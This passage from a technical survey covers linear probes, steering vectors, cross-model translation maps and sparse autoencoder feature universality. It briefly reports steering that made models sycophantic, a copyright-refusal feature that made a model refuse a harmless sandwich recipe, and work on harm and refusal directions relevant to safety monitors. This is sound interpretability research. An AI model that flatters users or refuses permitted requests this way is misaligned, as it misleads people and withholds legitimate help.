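| Llama 3.1 8B | 80.4% | 80.6% | 51.5% | 84.0% | 84.0% | 56.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 81.6% | 81.1% | 53.8% | 84.0% | 83.9% | 53.1% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 86.0% | 85.5% | 50.5% | 83.9% | 84.5% | 47.1% |
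| Qwen2.5 3B Instruct | 66.2% | 66.5% | 56.1% | 76.1% | 76.5% | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 70.1% | 70.1% | 57.9% | 80.6% | 80.2% | 52.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B Instruct | 57.6% | 58.4% | 51.7% | 65.9% | 65.0% | 46.6% |

Rescaling activations changed probe accuracy by less than one percentage point in every case, including two further tests on sentiment. Activation length alone was almost useless for predicting these properties, even in Gemma 2, where it varies widely. For properties like these, a researcher can therefore rescale activations before fitting a probe and lose almost no accuracy.

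Length matters more for steering. In another experiment, Aparin and Gaintseva rotated each activation until its cosine with the concept direction reached a target value, then either kept its original length or made it 20% longer. The perplexities below are multiples of the unsteered model's, and the task scores are changes in percentage points, averaged across models and datasets.

| Target cosine | Perplexity, same length | Perplexity, 20% longer | Task score, same length | Task score, 20% longer |
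|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.12 | +1.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | 1.69 | +6.0 | +6.0 |
| 0.5 | 7.98 | 6.21 | +6.7 | +7.3 |
| 0.7 | 151.8 | 83.5 | +3.5 | +4.8 |

At a target of 0.7, the extra length nearly halved the perplexity, but a model with 83.5 times its normal perplexity is hardly usable. At 0.3, steering already achieved most of its benefit, and the extra length made almost no difference. The result therefore matters mainly for very strong steering.

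When a steering vector is at right angles to an activation, adding enough of it to give the result a cosine of 0.7 with the vector makes the activation about 1.4 times as long. This extra length helps explain why ordinary addition can work better than methods that preserve length.

Aparin and Gaintseva suggest that a longer activation vector can hold more information besides the concept. One reason to doubt this is that normalization gives the next block the same input whether or not the vector is longer. A more likely explanation is that adding later blocks' outputs changes a longer vector's direction less, so any errors that steering causes in those outputs have less effect.

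### Refitted probes are not equally good

Probe accuracy for truthfulness and toxicity, which are close to what safety monitors look for, differs considerably between model families. The truthfulness probe for Gemma 2 9B was barely better than guessing, while the same method reached 73.6% on a Llama model about a ninth of its size. Someone who had tested the method only on Llama would greatly overestimate its accuracy on Gemma.

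Rescaling did not help, so length is not the cause. Gemma 2 also does not seem to lack readable directions in general. Wu and colleagues fitted linear probes that predict a city's latitude and longitude from the activation at its name. In all 17 models, including two from the Gemma 2 family, the probes explained 43% to 68% of the variation across unseen cities. With shuffled coordinates, they explained almost none.

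The layer, the token or the format of the examples may therefore suit Gemma badly, though Aparin and Gaintseva did not investigate this. The choice of token alone can matter a lot, as it did for Mishra and colleagues' harm monitor. So if a refitted probe does poorly, it makes sense to try other layers and tokens before concluding that the model doesn't represent the property.

A truthfulness probe of this kind separates true answers from false ones in a set of questions. Even a good one is not a lie detector, because a model can process a false answer without trying to deceive anyone.

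High accuracy can mislead, especially with more flexible probes. Nadaf trained small neural networks to predict an object's usual colour from activations in six models. The networks' top ten guesses included the right colour for 82% to 88% of unseen objects. But control networks trained on randomly reassigned colours scored 88% to 99% on their own labels. Because so few colours are common, a probe can do well by always guessing the most frequent ones. Rerunning this control on each new model shows whether a refitted probe has learned anything from the activations.

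### When a refitted steering vector fails

A steering vector can fail because the model can't do the task. Nadaf compared function vectors with prompts containing five worked examples. Each cell gives base-model accuracy with the vector, then with the examples.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | Mistral 7B v0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form the plural | 85%, 88% | 100%, 100% | 94%, 85% |
| Form the past tense | 89%, 96% | 95%, 100% | 82%, 93% |
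| Name the capital | 67%, 84% | 93%, 100% | 24%, 18% |
| Name the category | 9%, 9% | 90%, 92% | 32%, 12% |

The vectors did badly mostly where the worked examples did badly too. Mistral surely knows more than 18% of the capitals, so the prompt format or the scoring probably explains part of its low result. Without the worked examples as a baseline, comparing the three vectors would have suggested a large difference in steerability that may have little to do with architecture. The vector accuracies are also somewhat inflated, because Nadaf reports the best result over all layers and strengths.

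Prompt wording can matter as much as the model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the antonym vector produced the right answer 92% of the time with one template and 10% with another.

The choice of examples also affects the vector. Xenos and colleagues built steering vectors from a set in which about 90% of the examples came from one group of topics. The score for a simple average-based vector fell by 46%, and the vector pointed mostly towards the topic (cosine 0.85). Using the same examples and templates on both models makes researchers less likely to mistake such effects for differences in architecture.

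Vectors that work equally well can also affect the models' intermediate activations differently. Nadaf examined this with the logit lens, which applies the final norm and the unembedding to an earlier layer's activation to rank the tokens. When a vector made the instruction-tuned Mistral model name an object's colour, the share of prompts with the right answer among the lens's top ten tokens rose from 1% to 92%. For capitals in the base Llama model, that share never exceeded 8%, although the vector produced the right answer up to 88% of the time.

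A researcher who checked refitted vectors with the logit lens would therefore accept the Mistral vector and wrongly reject the Llama one. Applying the lens to the vector itself is no more reliable, since even vectors with over 90% accuracy pointed mostly to unrelated tokens. Measuring the steered model's behaviour on new prompts avoids both mistakes.

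## Translating a probe or steering vector from one model to another

Refitting a probe on a new model requires new labelled examples. A researcher who has few of them can instead try to translate the old probe or steering vector. They run the same ordinary text, which needs no labels, through both models, fit a map between the two sets of activations, and apply the map to the old probe or vector.

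A vector copied without a map has the wrong number of coordinates if the two models have different widths. Even if the widths match, the vector usually fails because the models represent features in different directions. *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (Bosco and Srinivasan, 2026) compared the directions that separate harmful from harmless prompts in transformers and state-space models. Without a map, the cosine similarity between the two models' directions was 0.01, no more than two random directions would typically have in 4,096 dimensions.

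### Fitting a rotation

The most restrictive useful map is a rotation or reflection. Let X_s hold the activations of the source model, where the probe comes from, with one column per text. Let X_t hold the target model's activations for the same texts. The orthogonal Procrustes method finds

R = argmin ‖RX_s − X_t‖², subject to RᵀR = I

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Because R preserves lengths, only the cross term depends on it, so the best R is the one that maximizes trace(RᵀX_tX_sᵀ). The singular value decomposition writes X_tX_sᵀ as UΣVᵀ, where U and V are orthogonal and Σ is diagonal with no negative entries. The trace then equals trace((UᵀRV)ᵀΣ). No entry of the orthogonal matrix UᵀRV can exceed 1, so the trace is largest when UᵀRV is the identity, which gives

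R = UVᵀ

Suppose two texts have the activations (1, 0) and (0, 2) in one model, and (0, 1) and (−2, 0) in a second model whose activations are rotated by a quarter-turn. If the columns of X_s and X_t are the first and second model's activations, the matrix X_tX_sᵀ has rows (0, −4) and (1, 0), with singular values 4 and 1. Replacing both singular values with 1 gives the matrix R with rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), which is the quarter-turn. A probe w from the first model then becomes Rw in the second, and a steering vector v becomes Rv.

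The fit minimizes squared error, so coordinates with very large values can dominate it. Bosco and Srinivasan therefore standardize each coordinate in both models before fitting. Standardizing rescales each axis separately, so the complete map from one model's raw activations to the other's is not a pure rotation, although they describe the result as a rigid rotation that can reorient a space but not reshape it.

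### Linear and affine maps

A linear map can also stretch and skew the space. Bosco and Srinivasan fit one with ridge regression,

W = X_tX_sᵀ(X_sX_sᵀ + λI)⁻¹

where a larger λ keeps the entries of W smaller. An affine map adds a constant offset.

If the map between two models stretches some directions, probes and steering vectors have to be translated differently. Suppose model B represents everything as model A does, except that its first coordinate is twice as large. The steering vector (1, 0) has to become (2, 0) to have the same effect, but the probe weights (1, 0) have to become (0.5, 0) to give the same score. In general, a steering vector from A goes through the map from A to B. A probe from A has to score B's activations as if they were A's, so its weights w become Pᵀw, where P is the matrix of the map from B to A. If the map is a rotation, the two procedures give the same result.

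### Why a flexible map proves less

A: A translated probe can work because both models represent the property similarly, or because the map learned the target model's own direction from the data used to fit it. With 1,000 texts and 4,096 dimensions, a linear map can usually send the source activations exactly to any 1,000 target vectors, even random ones, so a good fit on those texts is no evidence of similarity. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise notes that similarity measures that ignore invertible linear maps cannot distinguish two such sets of activations.

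Testing on new texts helps unless the map was fitted to harmful and harmless prompts and the probe detects harm. In that case, the difference between the two groups is one of the strongest patterns in the data, and the map may send many unrelated directions towards it. Bosco and Srinivasan found that the linear map could turn even a random source direction into one with a cosine similarity of up to 0.515 to the target model's own direction.

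One control fitted the map on mismatched pairs, in which the two models' activations came from different prompts. If the translated probe still worked, it would not matter whether the prompts matched. However, shuffling harmful and harmless prompts together also removes the information about which group each activation belongs to, so shuffling only within each group would be a stricter test. A second control sent random directions through the map to check whether they also worked. A third left a whole category of harmful prompts out of the fitting.

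A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million free parameters, half as many as a linear map, and can turn any one direction into any other. Bosco and Srinivasan also rely on the rotation itself as a safeguard, but their argument that it cannot create a new direction is therefore too strong. A rotation can line up many directions at once only if the angles between them already agree. A simpler safeguard is to fit the map on general text unrelated to the property.

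### Two training runs of one design

Models that differ only in their random seeds should be the easiest to translate between. When McCann moved an SAE between the nine small Pythia models without a map, the SAE explained between −211% and 75% of the variance in the activations, depending on the layer (predicting the average would give 0%). A rotation fitted on one batch of text raised this to 85–99%. The rotations did more than reorder the coordinates, since the closest reordering was only about 7% nearer to the fitted rotation than leaving the coordinates unchanged.

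High explained variance doesn't prove that the models share features, though. In a tiny two-layer model that McCann trained on sequences of brackets, the rotation raised explained variance to about 98–99%. But random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations scored 94–98%, so matching these two statistics is enough for most of the recovery. In the Pythia models, the strengths of individual SAE features had an average correlation of only 0.25 to 0.44 after rotation.

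Directions can also move during a single training run. McCann compared steps 3,000 and 143,000 of one Pythia run, using an SAE that explained 91% of the variance on the checkpoint it was trained on. On the other checkpoint, it explained −86% without any mapping between the two and 73% with a rotation. This was one layer of one run, so it gives only a rough idea of how much a tool degrades as training continues.

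McCann copied steering vectors for sentiment, choice of name and size of numbers into other models without rotating them. The vectors changed those models' predictions 1.8 to 10 times as much as the original model's. McCann calls this transfer "inverted", but KL divergence, the measure used, captures only the size of a change in predictions, not its direction. The results therefore show that copying is unreliable, but they don't show that it reverses the effect. McCann recommends rotating the vector first, which these experiments did not test.

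One copied vector did work in several bracket models that shared the same fixed input and output weights. It had almost the same effect on the predicted nesting depth in all of them, because the shared output weights fixed the direction that meant greater depth.

### Two sizes in one family

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) fitted affine maps between smaller and larger models of the same family. In model stitching, one model processes a text up to a middle layer, the map converts its activations, and the other model finishes the computation. The researchers trained a map in each direction on general web text, with a penalty when mapping an activation to the other model and back did not return the original.

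Stitching GPT-2 Small into GPT-2 Medium gave a loss of 3.08, almost the same as GPT-2 Small's own 3.07 but worse than GPT-2 Medium's 2.77. So the map preserved what the small model had computed, but the larger model did not add what was missing. Stitching Gemma 2 2B into Gemma 2 9B gave a loss of 3.28, worse than either the 2B model (2.52) or the 9B model (2.36) alone.

Probes trained on the residual stream of Pythia 70M also worked on Pythia 160M, where their average accuracy over eight datasets was close to that of probes trained on the larger model. Probes that used a few SAE features were less reliable. Without retraining, they beat chance on most datasets but did poorly on the code and language datasets.

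The steering results varied much more between concepts. Chen and colleagues built vectors that make Gemma 2 answer English prompts in another language. The table shows what share of the 2B model's 163 responses were in the intended language, first with its own vector and then with one translated from the 9B model.

| Language | Own vector | Translated vector |
|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% |
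| Spanish | 74% | 69% |
| Dutch | 67% | 64% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% |
| Polish | 62% | 18% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% |
| Latvian | 50% | 0% |

Languages that were more common in the web text tended to transfer better. The two models may represent rare languages differently, or the text used to fit the map may have contained too little Latvian for the map to translate it accurately. Fitting the map on text in these languages would help separate the two explanations.

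A translated vector can work better than the model's own. The 9B model's own French vector worked only 9% of the time, while the one translated from the 2B model worked 69%. The 9B model's own vector was presumably poor, so a researcher who compared only these two numbers would overrate the translation.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in SAE features from GPT-2. They had another model rewrite sentences, keeping the structure but changing the content. Features that responded to every version, such as one for the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently, while those that depended on the content tended to transfer either very well or very badly.

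Vectors for following formatting instructions transferred less well than vectors for languages. The researchers suspect the chat template caused this, because they computed the formatting vectors at the end of the prompt, after template tokens that were not in the map's training data. All their tests used pairs of models with the same tokenizer, so each token in one model had an exact counterpart in the other.

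### Seven models from three families

When two models have different numbers of layers, translating between them also requires deciding which layer of one corresponds to a given layer of the other. Most earlier work fixed these pairings in advance, often by matching layers at the same relative depth. *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues, 2026) describes several such methods, including one by Oozeer and colleagues (2025) that maps a single pair of layers. It also mentions the linear representation transferability hypothesis, the idea that an affine map can carry linear directions from one model to another, which was proposed as a way to steer large models with small ones.

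Their own method, MATCHA, learns which layers to combine. For each target layer ℓ, it computes a weighted average of all the source layers,

x̃_ℓ = Σ_j α_ℓj x_j, with α_ℓj = softmax_j(q_ℓ · k_j / √d)

where x_j is the activation at source layer j, q_ℓ is a learned vector for the target layer, and k_j is a linear function of x_j. The weights can therefore change from prompt to prompt. A linear map shared by all layers, followed by a small nonlinear network, then converts the average into the target model's activation space.

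Sudakov and colleagues trained MATCHA, which maps activations from one model to another, on about 1,000 general prompts for each of the 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For 81–85% of test prompts, the target model's activation closest to the mapped one came from the same prompt, compared with 69–76% when layers were paired by relative depth. MATCHA's learned layer weights mostly followed relative depth, but each target layer drew on several neighbouring source layers.

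They then took linear probes trained to detect wrong answers to trivia questions in one model and applied them to mapped activations from another. The table gives the AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

| Model that supplies the activations, relative to the probe's model | Relative depth | MATCHA |
|---|---|---|
| Same number of layers | 0.646 | 0.683 |
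| More layers | 0.654 | 0.658 |
| Fewer layers | 0.664 | 0.693 |

These scores are above chance but too low for a dependable hallucination detector. The summary of results doesn't include probes trained directly on each model, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost in translation. Some of the transfer may also come from detecting obscure questions rather than a shared representation of error. Obscure questions are hard for most models, so a probe that detected only obscurity would also score above chance on a new model.

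The extra flexibility of MATCHA's nonlinear network may not help probes. MATCHA scored highest in 9 of the 42 model pairs, while a version without the network scored highest in 11. Alignments involving Gemma were consistently worse, but only one of the seven models was a Gemma model, so the results don't show whether its architecture is the cause.

### From transformers to state-space and hybrid models

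Bosco and Srinivasan studied the most dissimilar pairs of models, translating harm probes from Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B to models that process context differently. Their main target was Falcon-Mamba 7B, a pure state-space model. They first trained probes at several places inside it and tested them on harmful and harmless prompts with closely matched wording. A classifier using only surface features of the text scored 0.54 on these prompts.

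| Reading site in Falcon-Mamba | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Step size Δ, which sets how much a token changes the recurrent state | 0.95 |
| Input coefficients B | 0.79 |
| Output coefficients C | 0.78 |
| Block output, before it joins the residual stream | 0.99 |

Replacing Δ with a constant left harm just as readable at the block's output. A probe can therefore detect harm well from Δ even though the model doesn't need Δ to carry that information.

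The Llama probe, after a rotation fitted on standardized activations, scored 1.00 on Falcon-Mamba, the same as a probe trained on Falcon-Mamba itself. With mismatched prompts, the score fell to 0.33. The rotated probe also scored 1.00 on RWKV-6, a recurrent model, and on Zamba2, a hybrid of attention and state-space layers. With mismatched prompts, the scores were 0.43 on RWKV-6 and 0.52 on Zamba2.

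Perfect scores can hide differences between probes, so Bosco and Srinivasan held out one of eight categories of harmful prompts at a time. The native and rotated probes both averaged 0.95. On discrimination, the hardest category, the native probe scored 0.78 and the rotated one 0.75. The close match shows that the rotated probe works on new kinds of harm, but it doesn't show how the map achieved this. Bosco and Srinivasan argue that a map that had merely found the target's own harm direction would not reproduce the pattern of which categories are hard. But such a map would make the rotated probe nearly a copy of the native one, so both would struggle with the same categories.

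An experiment with few labels gives better evidence that the source model contributes something. Bosco and Srinivasan used 4 to 64 labelled prompts from the target model either to fit a map between the two models or to compute a harm direction directly. On a category of harm that neither method had seen, the translated direction's AUROC was 0.032 to 0.046 higher than the direct one's. At a threshold that allowed 5% false alarms, it caught 74.2% of harmful prompts, compared with 62.8% for the direct method. Both methods used the same target prompts, so the advantage probably came from the original direction, which was based on many more labelled examples. Translation had no advantage on categories of harm that the methods had already seen.

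Sudakov and colleagues also report that translated directions can affect whether a model refuses a request, as do Bosco and Srinivasan. For this kind of steering, Bosco and Srinivasan found that they had to estimate the direction from a block's output before the model added that output to the residual stream. Directions estimated in the residual stream tended to make the models produce repetitive text, except in a narrow range of low steering strengths. Once they had a good direction, it made little difference whether they added it to the block's output or to the residual stream.

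This restriction does not apply to probes, since a harm probe on Llama's residual stream scored 1.00. It also does not apply to all steering, since many of Chen and colleagues' language vectors worked even though they came from the residual stream. One possible reason for the contrast is that, in the residual stream, the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts also includes topic and style information from earlier layers.

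### Do models converge on the same representations?

Successful translation seems to support the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. The hypothesis is that models converge on a shared statistical representation of the world as they become more capable, even if they differ in architecture, training data or type of input. The original evidence was that similarity scores between models' representations rose with the models' capability.

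*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) argues that two artefacts inflate similarity scores. Wider models can score higher even if their representations are unrelated. Deeper models have more pairs of layers to compare, which makes a high score more likely when researchers report only the best pair. Two 24-layer models have 576 possible pairs, while two 80-layer models have 6,400. Comparing the scores with those from shuffled data can correct for both artefacts.

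*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) reports that after this correction, the upward trend largely disappeared for several measures of overall geometry, including one based on Procrustes rotations, leaving little evidence of global convergence. The trend remained for measures of whether the same texts are each other's nearest neighbours. Two models may therefore both place a text about dogs closest to one about wolves but differ in how far they place both from one about tax law.

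The criticism is compatible with the translation results, because moving one probe requires the two models' representations to correspond only along the directions it uses. Harmful and harmless prompts form two broad groups, and a map can align these groups across models even if much of the remaining geometry differs. The results for rare languages show that other concepts may not carry over.

The translation results don't confirm the hypothesis either. None of these studies tested whether translation improves as models become more capable, and the models probably learned from much of the same web text, which could make them similar even if the hypothesis is false. Architecture can still change activations when translation succeeds, because researchers fit a new map for each pair of models, and that map can compensate for differences in length, rotation and the scale of individual coordinates.

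## Sparse autoencoders: do the same features appear in differently built models?

Researchers can transfer an SAE to another model through a fitted rotation or train a new one on that model. If they train a new one and report that SAEs "work" on the new architecture, they could mean three things. The new SAE may reconstruct each activation from a few features that people can describe. It may contain features similar to the old model's. Or removing or amplifying those similar features may affect both models' behaviour in the same way.

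Being able to describe a feature is weak evidence on its own. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on a GPT-2 model with random, untrained weights. Automated descriptions of the features could still score well at predicting which texts activated them. But few of the same features appeared when the researchers retrained the SAE with a different random seed.

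### Ways to match features

Researchers can compare features from two SAEs trained on the same model by their decoder directions, the vectors that features add to the reconstruction. They usually count two features as the same if the cosine similarity of these directions is at least 0.7. Comparing directions this way doesn't work across models, because their coordinates don't correspond.

Activation correlation avoids the problem by running the same text through both models. If a_i lists the strength of feature i on every token and b_j does the same for feature j in the other model, the score for feature i is

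ρ_i = max_j corr(a_i, b_j)

The comparison requires matching tokens, so these studies mostly use models with the same tokenizer. The correlation score reflects when and how strongly features activate, not what they do to the output. Suppose one feature from each model is active on the same two of ten tokens, with strengths 5 and 1 in the first model but 1 and 5 in the second. Their correlation is only 0.29.

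Jaccard similarity divides the number of tokens on which both features are active by the number on which at least one is. In the same example, it is 1, the maximum. But it counts a weak, accidental activation as much as a strong one.

Another approach compares the geometry of whole dictionaries. Researchers pair features across the two models, then check whether features that are close together in one model are also close together in the other. The result depends on which pairs they keep. A crosscoder needs no matching because it is a single dictionary trained on both models at once, with one direction per model for each feature. But its training favours shared features, so it can understate differences.

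### How much SAEs differ on the same model

Two SAEs trained on the same activations can learn partly different features, so only differences beyond that can count as differences between architectures. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) compared SAEs that differed only in their random seed. They paired features one to one and counted a pair as a match if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 for both the encoder and the decoder directions. On a feed-forward block of Pythia-160M, 42% of the 32,768 features had a match. On Llama 3 8B, with a dictionary of about 131,000 features, 30% did. Even with nine seeds for Pythia, about 35% of an average SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

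Many of the missing features look sensible. One Pythia SAE had a feature for abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, and its description predicted its activations well. The closest feature in the other SAE, with a similarity of 0.10, responded to characters inside longer words. If the citation feature appeared in a transformer but not in a Mamba model, the seed alone could explain the difference.

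Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, while 10% reappeared in at most 5%. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of runs, much more often than in Paulo and Belrose's experiments. The two studies used different models, layers and dictionary sizes, so each comparison between architectures needs its own baseline.

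The unstable features were active less often and tended to respond to surface patterns such as fragments of words. Removing four times as many of them did less damage than removing stable features. They lay in roughly the same lower-dimensional region in every run. If several true features lie in one plane, an SAE can represent that plane with many different sets of directions, and which set it learns may depend on the seed. In a synthetic test with 20 true features in a plane, features in that plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time, while the others nearly always did. Two SAEs can therefore find the same region of activation space but share few individual features.

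The type of SAE also matters. TopK keeps only the k strongest features for each token, JumpReLU learns a threshold for each feature, and the older L1 method penalizes the total strength of active features.

| SAE type | Average number of active features | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
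| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Someone who compared an L1 dictionary for an old model with a TopK dictionary for a new one could easily mistake this for an effect of the architecture. Using public suites can also lead to the opposite error. Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in Gemma Scope, a suite for the Gemma 2 models, started from the same seed, so those SAEs may agree more than SAEs trained from different seeds would.

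### Transformers and Mamba

The best-designed comparison is two years old and covers very small models. In *Towards Universality*, Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on every layer of Pythia-160M and a 130-million-parameter Mamba, which share a tokenizer and training data. For each Pythia feature, they found the most strongly correlated feature in Mamba. They repeated this matching with a second Pythia trained from a different seed, and with a second set of SAEs trained on the original Pythia.

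| What differs from the original | Average best correlation |
|---|---|
| Seed of the SAEs | 0.81 |
| Seed of the Pythia model | 0.76 |
| Architecture (Mamba) | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowered the average by only 0.02 more than retraining the same architecture did. In contrast, the models' individual neurons barely corresponded. Matched features appeared at about the same relative depth, so a feature from layer 4 of Pythia's 12 typically had its match around layer 8 of Mamba's 24. A repeat with RWKV, another recurrent design, gave similar but slightly lower scores.

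Simple features raise these averages. A feature that responds only to an opening bracket can have a correlation close to 1, and almost any model that keeps the current token in its residual stream could have such a feature. Features for broader themes mostly scored between 0.3 and 0.8, partly because two features with the same theme can respond most strongly to different examples.

To correct for feature complexity, Wang and colleagues took each feature's score against Mamba and subtracted its score against the second Pythia. Complex features tend to score low in both comparisons, so the subtraction cancels much of the effect of complexity. The difference was close to zero for more than 60% of features and between −0.22 and 0.14 for 90%.

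The comparison still slightly favors Mamba. Each layer's dictionary had 24,576 features, so a Pythia feature had about 590,000 possible partners in Mamba's 24 layers but half as many in the second Pythia. A larger pool makes a high best score more likely, so the difference in architecture may lower the score by somewhat more than 0.02. The result still suggests that most of the simpler features recur.

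Wang and colleagues also examined induction, the completion of a repeated "A B" pattern. In Mamba, induction depended mostly on the recurrent state of one layer. They replaced the input to that state, one position at a time, with the input from an altered text. Replacing it at B had almost no effect, but replacing it at the token after B lowered the score for B by about 9 to 17 logits.

The cause is a short convolution, which mixes each token's vector with those of the three tokens before it and combines the information about A and B one position late. The same delay appeared in a task about choosing a name, and Wang and colleagues don't know why Mamba uses it. A researcher who tested the state's input only at B, where a transformer would store the information, would wrongly conclude that this layer plays no part.

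The two models therefore seem to use a similar algorithm for induction. But this experiment intervened on parts of Mamba's layers, not on the matched SAE features, so it doesn't show that matched features have the same causal role.

### A claim of 99.98% alignment

In a newer study, *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers*, Nagaraj, Oruganti and colleagues (2026) conclude that 99.98% of 12,288 features from Mamba-130m are aligned with features from Pythia-70m. For each Mamba feature, they found the most similar of 32,768 Pythia features, using Jaccard similarity over 10 million tokens.

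The overlap scores don't support this. The highest Jaccard similarity was 0.412, and any score above 0.35 counted as "aligned". If two features are active equally often, a Jaccard similarity of J means they coincide on a share 2J/(1 + J) of each feature's activations. That share is 52% at the 0.35 threshold and only 58% for the best match.

Nagaraj and colleagues chose the cut-off after looking at the same scores, and they acknowledge that they have no chance baseline. Chance overlap depends heavily on how often features are active. Two unrelated features would have a Jaccard similarity of about 0.005 if each were active on 1% of tokens, but about 0.33 if each were active on 50%. A Pythia feature that was active on every token would match every Mamba feature, with a score equal to the share of tokens on which the Mamba feature was active. Mamba features active on 35% to 41% of tokens would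 then produce almost exactly the reported range without sharing any concept with Pythia. Comparing the scores with those for shuffled activations would show whether chance overlap could explain them.

The same paper offers the hypothesis that Mamba's fixed-size state forces unrelated formatting patterns into one feature. One Mamba feature responded to URL slashes, hyphens and times in tables, while its closest Pythia feature responded only to the times. This is only one pair of features, and the Mamba dictionary was less than half the size of the Pythia dictionary, which could also make features merge.

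### The geometry of whole dictionaries

Lan, Torr and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, paired features by how strongly their activations correlated, then compared the arrangement of their decoder directions. They used SVCCA to find patterns that the two sets share after a separate linear transformation of each, and RSA to test whether the distances between features agree in the two sets.

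For middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, the similarity between the two models' sparse autoencoder features was 0.70 by SVCCA, against 0.009 for random pairings. By RSA it was only 0.195, though random pairings scored almost zero. The features therefore correspond well after stretching and skewing the space, but the distances between them match only loosely.

These scores also cover only a minority of the features. Lan and colleagues dropped pairs that responded mainly to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no top tokens in common, and cases where several features had the same partner. This typically left about 20% of the pairs, but only 7% in a comparison of two Llama models.

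Groups of features with related meanings also scored well. SVCCA was 0.83 for 24 emotion features in two Pythia models. Random pairings within that group scored 0.15, compared with 0.05 for a group of 228 time features, so small groups get higher scores by chance. All the models were transformers, and each pair shared a tokenizer, so the study is evidence that features have similar arrangements across model sizes and versions, but it can't show whether this holds for a state-space model.

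### Crosscoders between model families

A crosscoder combines the two models' activations x_A and x_B into one list of feature strengths and rebuilds both from it:

f = g((E_A x_A + E_B x_B)/2), x̂_A = D_A f, x̂_B = D_B f

Here E_A and E_B are the encoders, g keeps only the strongest features, and D_A and D_B hold each feature's directions in the two models. If a feature's direction is long in A and close to zero in B, the feature belongs mainly to A. But a shared feature reduces two reconstruction errors at once, so training tends to find shared features first.

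Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, were the first to use crosscoders to compare models from different families. They reserved some features for each model by fixing those features' directions in the other model at zero. In a synthetic test, this recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but also produced more false positives. They then compared Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with Qwen3 8B, and GPT-OSS 20B with a DeepSeek model built on Qwen3 8B. Because the tokenizers differed, they first had to align matching stretches of text.

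Qwen had a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. Strengthening it made the model produce propaganda about Tiananmen Square, and weakening it led to a more truthful answer. Llama had a feature for American exceptionalism. GPT-OSS had a feature that the researchers had not expected, which controlled refusals over copyright. Strengthening it made the model refuse to give a recipe for a peanut butter sandwich.

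The researchers also tested the shared features causally. They took a vector that made Llama sycophantic, found the shared features closest to it, and built a Qwen vector from those features' directions in Qwen. This vector made Qwen sycophantic in much the same way. Few other results connect matched features to behaviour in two model families.

Exclusive features are harder to verify. Jiralerspong and Bricken fitted a linear map between the models and treated a feature as exclusive if the mapped feature didn't have the same effect in the other model. But fitted maps can fail on rare material, as they did for steering vectors in Latvian, so a failed transfer might only mean that the map was poor. Jiralerspong and Bricken also caution that exclusivity concerns how a model represents a concept. Llama may be able to describe the Chinese government's positions without having a matching direction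 for them.

The results vary between runs. Across five crosscoders that differed in seed or in the number of reserved features, the Communist Party feature appeared in all five and the American feature in four. Most of the exclusive features reflected no meaningful difference in behaviour. The political features probably come from the models' training data or later fine-tuning, so they aren't evidence that architecture changed what the models represent.

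### Extreme tokens and scaling

The long vectors that pre-norm models produce at attention sinks can dominate an SAE's training. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan ranked SAE features by how much the model's loss rose when they removed each one. In five models, including GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 7B, 43.5 to 48 of the 50 most important features did not recur when the SAE was trained with another seed, compared with 19 to 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

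This happens because an SAE can rebuild one dominant direction in many ways. It can produce the vector (1, 0) with a single feature in that direction, or with two features, (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), each at strength 0.625, because their second coordinates cancel. Removing either of the two spoils the cancellation, so each looks important. TopK does not favour either solution, but an L1 penalty favours the single feature because its total strength is 1 instead of 1.25. With L1 training, 95% to 100% of the top 50 features recurred in every model tested.

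The same direction inflates reconstruction scores. If it holds a share w of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

total error ≈ (1 − w) × error on everything else

The SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the activation spikes unexplained. Two architectures with different spikes can therefore have very different scores for total variance explained, even if their SAEs capture the remaining variance equally well.

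The dominant direction was weakest in the two Gemma 2 models, where it accounted for 70% and 78% of the variance, and about 90% of their top features recurred. Their sandwich normalization may be the reason, since it shrank spikes in the controlled runs by Sun and colleagues, but nobody has tested this directly. DINOv2, an image model, gives more direct evidence. Adding register tokens, which have no image content and take over the extreme values, reduced the dominant direction's share of the variance from 96% to about 4% and nearly eliminated the gap between the total error and the error outside that direction.

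Researchers use several remedies, and the best one depends on the model:

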